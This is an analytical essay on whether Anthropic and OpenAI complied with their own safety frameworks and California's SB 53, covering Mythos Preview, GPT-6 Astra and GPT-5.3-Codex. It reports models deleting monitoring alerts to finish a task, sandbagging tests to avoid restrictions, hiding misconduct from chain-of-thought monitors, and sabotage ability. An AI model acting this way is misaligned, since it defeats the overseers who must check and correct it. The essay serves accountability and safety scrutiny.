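*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic probably broke the public-deployment rule and may have broken the internal-use rule. The post credits Anthropic's own Claude Opus with spotting the public-deployment problem during drafting.

That argument starts from the system card, where Anthropic explains its decision-making by citing the public-deployment rule and then stating that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its last Risk Report. This suggests that Anthropic thought the rule applied on April 7. But on that date the company was announcing Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find security flaws in important software, rather than offering the model to everyone. The programme had eleven launch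 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic had also extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The author sees no principled reason to count the limited release on April 7 as a public deployment but not the earlier limited release. If the earlier release counts, the analysis was due when the launch partners got access.

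Anthropic could argue that the public deployment began when the 40 additional organisations joined, a defence the author anticipates and finds arbitrary. It is unclear whether those organisations had to wait until April 7. The size of the group also seems a poor guide to the danger, because the launch partners run so much of the world's software that a mistake in their systems could spread very widely. The author calls them close to the worst possible recipients of a model that might be misaligned.

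One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the general public can use the model. Under this reading, the rule did not apply in March or April, and Anthropic published its analysis voluntarily. The commenter suggested that Anthropic's staff had copied the passage in the system card from an earlier card, or had written it while they still planned a general release.

Other passages in the system card support this reading. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model for which it published a system card without making the model generally available commercially. It says documentation is important "despite the lack of general access", which makes publishing the card sound more like a choice than a duty. In a footnote, it explains that it renamed a section because "the model has not been released". But elsewhere in the card it writes that it decided to release the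 model to a small number of partners. The wording is too inconsistent for any single passage to settle the argument.

Another commenter had lost patience with this kind of defence, saying that Anthropic often implies it will do something and then, when people complain, points out that it never quite promised to. The commenter argued that if the company does not want to be held to commitments it did not intend, it should write clearer ones. This is a reasonable rule for interpreting the policy, since Anthropic wrote it alone and courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it.

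The author objects that the general-public reading leaves a gap. Version 3.0 has a rule for public models and a rule for internal ones, but none for a model that dozens of outside companies can use and ordinary customers cannot. According to Anthropic's changelog, Version 2.0 set different safeguards for "general access systems" and for models given only to sufficiently trusted users. So when Anthropic wrote the newer rule, it knew that a limited release was a separate category, and it already had a clearer term for general availability. It may have used "public" as a looser word for general availability.

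The author would prefer to count any deployment outside Anthropic as public. Taken literally, this is too broad, because Anthropic gives unreleased models to government bodies and other outside testers. It would have to publish its analysis before those testers had produced the results that the analysis is supposed to include. An exception for safety testing would solve this, but Version 3.0 contains neither the broad rule nor the exception.

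The rule can therefore be read consistently in two ways. If a limited release counts, Anthropic was probably several weeks late. If only general availability counts, Anthropic was not late, but the rule would also have let it give the model to any number of chosen companies without publishing an analysis. The claim that the duty arose exactly on April 7 depends on distinguishing the launch partners from the other organisations, and nobody has offered a good reason for that distinction. The case for a procedural breach is decent but unproven.

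### A clock that starts when Anthropic decides

The case under the internal-use rule is weaker. Anthropic published its analysis 42 days after staff started using the model. The analysis was 12 days late if Anthropic determined on the first day that the model was in scope, but not late if Anthropic made that determination on or after March 8 or never made one. Anthropic has not published a determination.

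Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was in scope. In its risk update, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Staff were using the model heavily in research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The LessWrong post reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked about the rule, answered that there was a strong case for including the model. The rule compares internal models with public ones, so on this view "significant" describes the size of the increase in risk, and Anthropic had itself reported an increase.

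The author was less convinced, because an increase from one very low level of risk to another might not be significant in absolute terms. A long analysis of whether a model is dangerous also doesn't show that Anthropic believed it was. The author guessed that Anthropic would not describe its use of the model as large-scale, fully autonomous research, although that description would not be absurd. A model could be in scope without crossing any of the thresholds, so whether this one crossed a threshold is a separate question.

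The policy's wording supports the critics, because an internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it "could" pose significant additional risks, which is a fairly low bar. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Anthropic says it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, so it presumably thought the model could be dangerous. But the model passed the review, and staff might reasonably have concluded that it posed no significant additional risk.

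Anthropic may also have learned about the risk later, in which case a determination in mid-March could have been honest. It admits that it discovered some problems in its safety processes only after staff had used the model internally. It also found late in its evaluations that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

All this uncertainty arises because Version 3.0 gives Anthropic 30 days to publish after it determines that a model is in scope, but sets no deadline for that decision. Staff could use a dangerous model for months without deciding whether it was in scope, and the 30 days would not begin. The internal-use rule has no cautious default like the one in Version 2.2, so Anthropic has no duty to publish an update while the question is undecided.

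The author would like Anthropic to decide before internal use begins. This makes sense for sabotage, since a model can start tampering with a company's work as soon as it has access. But staff learn a great deal about a model by using it, so an early decision might be badly informed. Anthropic could make a provisional determination before internal use and a final one within a fixed period afterwards, which would give outsiders a date to check.

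Some LessWrong readers raised a related question about why the February Risk Report, published at about the same time as Version 3.0, omitted Mythos Preview. A Risk Report has to cover any internal model that is in scope when Anthropic publishes it, and some readers found the timing suspicious. It is more likely that staff had not yet made a determination. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have avoided the question by delaying internal use for a day or two. If staff had not yet decided, the report's coverage again depended on when they made the determination.

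### Anthropic's response

As of May 25, 2026, Anthropic had not replied to the accusation in the discussion under the LessWrong post or mentioned the dispute in its public log of policy updates.

Anthropic rewrote these rules in Version 3.3 of the policy, released on May 26, which it said "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". It did not say what had prompted the change. Version 3.4, released in July, fixes only some of the faults that the LessWrong post had listed in the old wording.

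| Fault in Version 3.0 | Wording in Version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| No definition of public deployment | Still no definition |
| No deadline for deciding whether an internal model is in scope | Still no deadline |
| A confusing footnote on which risks count for internal models | Two named risks, high-stakes misalignment and automated research |
| Unclear what counts as a "significant" risk | Still a matter of judgement, but Anthropic now compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed |

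The two faults that caused most of the dispute therefore remain. If Anthropic gave another model to selected companies, readers could again disagree about whether the release was public. The internal-use rule has also become more important, because Anthropic now lets a Risk Report describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The report can omit a model that staff start using during those 30 days, and the public may have to rely on a separate update to learn about its risks.

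Anthropic could settle most of the factual questions by publishing the date the first partner got access and the date, if any, on which it determined that the model was in scope. The outside reviewer who checks its procedural compliance each year could ask for both dates. Outsiders would find it harder to settle what "public deployment" means, because the Responsible Scaling Officer is still responsible for interpreting the policy.

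The LessWrong post that made the accusation calls it nitpicking and says the details matter little for the risk of human extinction, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. Whether such small failures predict larger ones is a broader question, but the missed steps also did more immediate harm by delaying information that people could have used.

### What people would have learned, and when

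In the Bing case, a review in autumn 2022 would have let the joint safety board examine GPT-4 before Microsoft gave it to users in India, and the board could have asked for changes or refused approval. OpenAI's directors might also have heard of the plan in time to object. One of them instead learned of the test informally, after a board meeting. The public found out about the test in February 2023 but, because of Microsoft's denial, could not confirm which model had been used until later. Even with a review, the users in India might have learned nothing, since approval would not have required Microsoft to tell them what they were testing.

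Google's model card was meant for people outside the company. If Google had published the full version with the model on March 25, customers, researchers and governments would have known from the start which dangers Google had tested for and that the model was significantly better at hacking than its predecessors. Instead, they got an outline after 22 days and the details after 34. The findings were fairly reassuring, so an earlier report might not have changed anyone's behaviour. But during those weeks nobody outside Google could have known the findings were reassuring, and worse findings would have stayed hidden for just as long.

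The launch partners for Mythos Preview had the most immediate use for the analysis, because they were letting the model work on their software. They would have learned from an analysis in March that the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles and that, in rare cases, earlier versions had hidden what they were doing. Anthropic may have warned them privately. Even on time, however, the risk update would have helped them only a little, because Anthropic did not consider dangers from outside use in it, on the grounds that the model was not available for general access.

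If Anthropic had placed the model in scope of the internal-use rule on the first day, other developers, governments and the public would have known by March 26 that its staff were relying on a model with a higher misalignment risk than any before it. They learned this on April 7, when the model had been in use inside the company for six weeks.

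## OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In the Mythos dispute, nobody outside Anthropic knew when the company had decided that a rule applied, but OpenAI's critics cannot tell whether OpenAI made a comparable decision at all. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model.

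The accusation is based on OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Its four categories of risk are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework rates risk in tiers from one to three, but OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July or Astra in September.

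The count of three violations is debatable. A court might treat the preview and the July release as one violation because they involved the same family of models, which OpenAI first gave to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The count could also be higher, because OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 in August and again used the levels of its older Preparedness Framework to describe them.

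### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to assess its models and record the results. It came close to promising a risk tier but did not expressly promise to publish one. Forlini describes a stronger commitment to assess each new model in all four categories, assign it a tier in each and apply the mitigations for that tier.

OpenAI commits fairly firmly to assessing its models. It writes that models covered by the framework "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment, and that it decides in advance which scores suggest a new tier. It says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

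The promise to assign a tier is looser, because OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". The company could therefore argue that a tier was not practicable for a particular model. But it also says, without that qualification, that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Staff could hardly do this without forming some view of which tier the model belonged in.

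Harmful manipulation is an exception because OpenAI never wrote tiers for it. The framework has a heading for the category and a warning that "this risk tier" may change, but no description of a tier. OpenAI therefore had no rating to leave out, although one could fairly criticise it for listing a risk it had no settled way to measure.

OpenAI says it documents the results of its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but it does not say that the details will include a tier. It also says that the Model Report is what California law calls a transparency report, which must include a public summary of results. If OpenAI recorded a tier as one of those results, the law arguably required it to publish at least the substance of that tier, even though the framework did not.

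Most of these passages describe what OpenAI does rather than what it will do, but that is a weak defence because SB 53 makes the framework binding, and the framework consists largely of such descriptions. OpenAI could better defend itself by pointing to the vague phrases. It has already had one dispute of this kind, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and according to Fortune (2026) it conceded then that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous".

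### Levels in place of tiers

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two documents in almost the same words before the accusation, when it announced the new framework on May 28.

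On this view, OpenAI did rate its models but used the older framework's labels, High and Critical. Those labels match the newer tiers reasonably well in two of the four categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, which is much the same as Tier 2 for CBRN. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Tier 3 has almost the same wording. OpenAI's explanation of why Astra is Critical in cybersecurity also closely matches Tier 3 for cyber offence.

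| Category | Tiers in the new framework | OpenAI's published rating of Astra | Tier a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Critical | Tier 3 |
| CBRN | Three, mainly about biological and chemical threats | High in biology and chemistry | Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Below High in AI self-improvement | Unclear |

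OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which presumably means Tier 2 in both.

Forlini's claim that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories is too strong, at least for Astra. The biology section of Astra's card shows in some detail how OpenAI gets from a test to a rating. One test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI set the warning score at 31 per cent, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56 per cent. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

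For cyber offence and CBRN, the missing tiers look like a labelling problem. OpenAI could fix it by adding a line to each card stating the equivalence, which readers now have to work out themselves. The equivalence is imperfect, though. OpenAI says the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and the High rating for biology and chemistry does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

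### Why the reply fails on loss of control

The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could partly answer this by arguing that it assessed self-improvement, the settled part of the category, and found Astra below High. Fortune (2025) described the April 2025 version as covering the possibility that models "will self-improve and escape human control", and OpenAI still rates its models on self-improvement. In the new framework, self-improvement is also the only part of loss of control for which OpenAI does not call the tiers exploratory.

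But the loss-of-control tiers also cover a model's general ability and its capacity to deceive. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to do so. A Tier 2 model has roughly an expert's impact on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection by various evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out its escape from human control. A model could be poor at improving AI systems and still be very good at hiding what it does, so a self-improvement rating cannot determine its tier.

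OpenAI did test Astra for such abilities. It found that Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was better at concealing misconduct when told to. Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning missed some of this misconduct. Monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better, but still failed in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra would succeed.

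These results could support a Tier 2 rating. OpenAI stresses that the worrying ones come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. This is reassuring about Astra's normal behaviour, but Tier 2 describes what a model can do, and a model that hides its conduct on request has shown some of that capability. There is also a decent case against Tier 2, because Astra could not hide complex reasoning from monitors that saw everything it did. Whether Astra evades detection "reliably" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI has not published its judgement. The framework also does not explain how to classify a model that meets only part of a tier's description.

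OpenAI's reply therefore fails on loss of control, because the company published a great deal of evidence about the risk but no conclusion in the terms of its own framework. In the alignment and monitoring sections of the card, OpenAI gives many failure rates but doesn't specify a score that would put a model in Tier 2, although it does specify one for the High level in biology. Without such a score, outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI thinks Astra is to Tier 3, or whether its next model has moved up a tier.

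### Unmade, unrecorded or unpublished

If a system card contains no tier, OpenAI may never have determined one, may have determined one without recording it, or may have recorded one without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, but not all of them breach the framework.

Failing to determine a risk tier would be a clear breach if OpenAI had not assessed loss of control at all, because the company says it estimates that risk and tests its models before deployment. Astra's system card makes it very unlikely that OpenAI skipped the assessment. More plausibly, staff ran the tests and discussed the results but never compared them with the tiers. OpenAI could then cite the words "where appropriate and practicable" and the exploratory status of most of the category, but it would still have to explain how it reviewed the tiers for each category before accepting the risk. If this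 happened, it was probably a procedural breach, though a court could reasonably side with OpenAI.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI made a determination would be the scores it says it sets in advance. If staff wrote down before testing which loss-of-control results would suggest Tier 2, they had at least prepared to make a determination. Without such scores, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had made one as its framework describes.

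A breach is easier to judge if OpenAI assigned a tier but didn't record it. Suppose OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed in a meeting that Astra was in Tier 1 for loss of control, and nobody wrote this down. OpenAI would have broken its promise to document the results of its assessments. It also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. A written justification that doesn't name a tier might meet this second promise but not the first. Emails or testimony from people at the meeting could show that the group had reached a conclusion, and the Model Report would show whether anyone had recorded it.

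An unpublished determination might not breach the framework if the details OpenAI did publish were adequate, but it could still breach the Act's separate duty to summarise results. OpenAI might answer that its long system card is a fair summary. That is persuasive for cyber offence but less so for loss of control, where the card gives no equivalent rating. Secrecy would be a weak excuse, because the company has already described how Astra evades monitors, and an attacker would learn little more from a number from one to three. The Model Report could settle this question too, if its edit history showed that the tier was there before the release. A tier added after September 14 would not settle it, because staff could have added it in response to the news.

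The most likely explanation for the missing loss-of-control tier is that OpenAI ran the tests but never assigned one. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and its older framework has no matching category that would have required it to assign one. If OpenAI had recorded a tier, it could have told Fortune, but its not doing so is only weak evidence because companies facing legal claims often say as little as possible.

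None of these explanations would establish a substantive breach. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework doesn't list mitigations by tier. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and an acceptable level of remaining risk. So even proof that Astra belonged in Tier 3 for loss of control wouldn't settle whether its safeguards were good enough.

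### After the accusation

OpenAI had easy opportunities to add the tiers when it amended the Astra system card on September 22 and 29. Those amendments corrected some health scores and added appendices on two more models and a new agent product. There is no mention of tiers in the card's log of changes through September 29.

California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The state claims public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A state investigation could in principle obtain the Model Report. But the Attorney General says OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An employee who had seen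 the report could settle the question faster by disclosing what it says, and SB 53's whistleblower protections might apply.

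## GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards it allegedly lacked

An earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, was about what OpenAI's public determination required, whereas with GPT-6 Astra critics could not tell whether OpenAI had made one. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. The Midas Project said the rating required safeguards against both misuse by customers and misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It accused OpenAI of providing only the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI replied that it needed the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods.

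The GPT-5.3-Codex case is the clearest public allegation of a substantive breach, largely because OpenAI itself published most of the evidence. The allegation depends on the answers to four questions.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The Midas Project's position | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the model reached the High threshold? | Possibly, so OpenAI treated it as High | OpenAI's own rating triggers the duties | On the rating, though nobody has shown the capability |
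| Did the rating require misalignment safeguards? | Only with long-range autonomy, which the model lacked | Yes | No |
| Were those safeguards missing? | Its monitoring would not have met the standard | Yes | Largely |
| Did the model cause harm? | No claim of harm | No claim of harm | Yes |

### High as a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

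OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests for these abilities. In the first, the model breaks into programs to find a hidden piece of text. In the second, it attacks web applications with real flaws, without seeing their source code. In the third, Cyber Range, it must carry out a complete attack across a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

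OpenAI considers these passes necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and they were tidier than real ones. The security company Irregular also gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack problems, and the model solved none. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out.

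Sam Altman was less careful on release day, calling GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). Goldman also reports that OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, and reserved the most sensitive security uses for vetted professionals.

A developer that gives a model a precautionary rating commits to safeguards without admitting that the model is dangerous. Similarly, a laboratory can handle an unidentified powder under its anthrax rules without claiming that the powder is anthrax, and a technician who takes off his mask breaks those rules even if the powder turns out to be harmless. Precautionary ratings make sense for AI models because a developer can often add protections faster than it can determine what a model can do.

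The framework does not mention precautionary ratings. Under its written procedure, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI did not argue on this basis, though it could have, that it had adopted the High safeguards voluntarily. It wrote in the system card that the High treatment was "activating the associated safeguards", and in a note on the disputed wording it discussed deployments "classified as High capability". Both phrases tie the safeguards to the classification rather than to the model's actual capability.

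The precautionary rating settles the first question for the purpose of the safeguards, but it leaves a gap in the case for a substantive breach. If the misalignment clause applied and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI failed to meet a requirement it had accepted, but it would still be unknown whether the model was actually over the threshold. The rating is unusually helpful to critics because they can prove that failure without proving that the model was over the threshold.

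It may also discourage developers from using such ratings, much as Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. But a company that could choose which duties came with the label would get credit for caution without doing everything the label requires. Holding companies to all the duties seems the better rule, and it fits the cautious default in Anthropic's Version 2.2.

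### What the clause says

OpenAI's table of cybersecurity rules has separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. At the High level, the required safeguards are security controls, protections against misuse for external deployment, and protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Long-range autonomy appears only in the risk column.

| Source | What it says about misalignment safeguards | How long-range autonomy comes in |
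|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | Required "for large-scale internal deployment" | It doesn't |
| Framework, risk column | Nothing | "In conjunction with" it, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the tracking of all other risks |
| System card, February 2026 | Needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | As a condition of the requirement |

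The misalignment requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, so the alleged breach was running GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company without the safeguards, which could have begun before the public release. OpenAI never defined "large-scale", so it might have argued that its internal use was too small to count, but its published defence rests on autonomy instead.

OpenAI's reading has a reasonable basis. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, and the only misalignment risk in that row of the table arises when a model combines cyber skill with autonomy. The framework also requires staff to identify the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards accordingly. If a model cannot act alone for long enough to escape or sabotage anything, staff could reasonably conclude that the safeguards would have nothing to prevent.

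Some independent evidence also suggests that the wording was unclear. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. A footnote adds that they might apply only alongside long-range autonomy. The post also calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so this reading was not an attempt to excuse the company.

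The first argument for the plain wording is that the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, although OpenAI evidently knew how to attach conditions to its requirements. It limited the misuse requirement to external deployment and the misalignment requirement to large-scale internal deployment.

An appendix on misalignment safeguards makes OpenAI's reading harder still to accept. In it OpenAI lists five claims that it could use to show that the risk is low enough:

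- The model lacks the ability to act autonomously.
- It reliably applies human values.
- It reliably follows instructions.
- Human and AI overseers would catch harmful actions.
- The system it runs in leaves it no way to cause harm.

OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement, which it would have had little reason to do if a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied. The appendix suggests that staff should first accept that the requirement applies and then use evaluations to show that the model cannot act alone.

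One other passage helps OpenAI's case a little. Long-range autonomy is among the framework's "Research Categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track. As a "potential response" to autonomy, OpenAI says it would require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in a tracked category. This could mean that the report is due only when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But the passage also covers biology and self-improvement, where a High rating alone brings no misalignment requirement, so it has a purpose even if High cyber capability is enough by itself.

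Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's own account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The plain reading is better than OpenAI's, which is possible but requires taking a condition from the description of a risk and reading it into a requirement that doesn't include it.

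### Could the model work alone?

If the plain reading is right, OpenAI could still have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Both readings therefore depend on whether the model can act alone, but they set different burdens of proof. Under the plain reading, OpenAI needs the safeguards unless its evaluations show that the model cannot act alone, whereas under its own reading it needs them only once it concludes that the model can.

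OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a severe cyberattack. This includes tricking people when the attack requires it. An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

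A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability in question. OpenAI's example is TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. Success on these tasks shows some capacity for independent work, but much less than a model would need to plan and finish an attack over several days. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no robust way to set a threshold. Without a threshold, staff could not tell from a proxy score when a model had become autonomous.

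The Safety Advisory Group's confirmation has some value because its members could see evidence that outsiders could not. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and makes the final decision on each release, so the confirmation is best treated as an informed opinion from inside the company that can't replace the missing tests.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The system card contains evidence both for and against the model's autonomy, some of it more specific than this benchmark result.

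The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model early, found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off so many alerts that the test locked it out. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The testers had not planned for this. The model was following instructions to attack, so the episode is not evidence of bad intentions, but disabling a monitoring system is close to the danger OpenAI described in its framework.

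Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it. It scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy relies primarily on inability. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could conceal its sabotage under realistic monitoring.

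Other results support OpenAI. The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage problems. During Irregular's tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and had to be restarted. This makes it poorly suited to a long unsupervised attack. It also failed two of the hardest Cyber Range scenarios, one about avoiding detection and one about hijacking network infrastructure.

OpenAI's own definitions raise a further difficulty. One way a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity is by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. Automating an entire attack is very close to carrying one out without human direction. A model could have the first ability without the second if, for instance, a person has to steer it between stages or make the phone call that tricks an employee. Still, a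 company that cannot rule out the first ability should not be very confident that it can rule out the second.

OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently, which is a stronger objection than any argument about the table's layout. It assumed the model had high cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it did not assume high autonomy because it lacked evidence of it, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker. Had it applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

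### What was missing

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and could restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Outside testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they were given. But the Midas Project's complaint was about the other requirement.

To address misalignment, OpenAI had a system that reviewed its staff's use of Codex models after the fact. The company wrote that this monitoring would not protect against harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It said it was accelerating its work on evaluations and other safeguards for internal use.

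That comes close to conceding the third question. The framework's appendix lists after-the-fact monitoring among the safeguards that could support a claim of reliable oversight, so OpenAI might have tried to base such a claim on it, but the company judged the system inadequate. Delayed review can reveal sabotage but can't stop it, and a model with strong cyber skills might tamper with the records before anyone reads them.

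OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo found little covert deception. These findings could have supported a claim under the appendix that the model's behavior made it safe. But OpenAI did not present them as meeting the High standard, and Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, in some cases while reasoning about avoiding deployment restrictions.

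Nobody has alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex sabotaged OpenAI's research or escaped its control. This affects how serious the lapse was, if it was one, but does not answer the second question. The requirement depends on the model's rating and how OpenAI uses it, and OpenAI was supposed to have the safeguards in place before any harm occurred.

### Clarifying the rule before release

OpenAI says it had only "recently realized" that the framework could seem to require the safeguards for every internal deployment of a High model. It explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised to state it more explicitly in later versions. The company deserves some credit for raising the problem itself, on the day of the release, and much of the case against it relies on what it disclosed.

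Calvin argued that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI was responsible for clarifying them first. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since companies write their own plans and can change them.

OpenAI had time to prepare. In the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". Its framework also commits it to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. Staff preparing for the first High model had good reason to check what the rating would require.

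Amending the framework would not have been especially difficult either. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. A note in a system card is a weaker substitute. Either it clarifies what the framework always meant, which changes nothing, or it adds a new condition, in which case OpenAI relaxed a requirement when it first applied, without revising the framework.

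Drafts and emails from early 2025 could show whether the people who wrote the table always meant autonomy to be a condition. If they did, the charge that OpenAI invented an excuse would fail. This evidence would be less useful as a defence to a claim that OpenAI broke its published framework. Outsiders could rely only on the published words, and if private intentions counted, a company could escape an inconvenient promise by explaining afterwards what it had meant.

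### The attorney general and the later wording

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February, Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the allegation. A representative said the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is over the attack on Hugging Face.

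No court has ruled on what the clause means, so the breach remains alleged. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. On the published evidence, OpenAI probably ran the model without safeguards that its framework required, but a court could accept that the clause was ambiguous or that the model's lack of autonomy made the safeguards unnecessary.

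OpenAI seems not to have changed the wording for at least several months. In May 2026, its developer guidance, *Cyber Safety*, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In late July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) still listed misalignment protections for heavy internal use among the measures that a High rating should trigger. Meanwhile, OpenAI had kept building models that raised the same question. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, that model was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the High cybersecurity mitigations.

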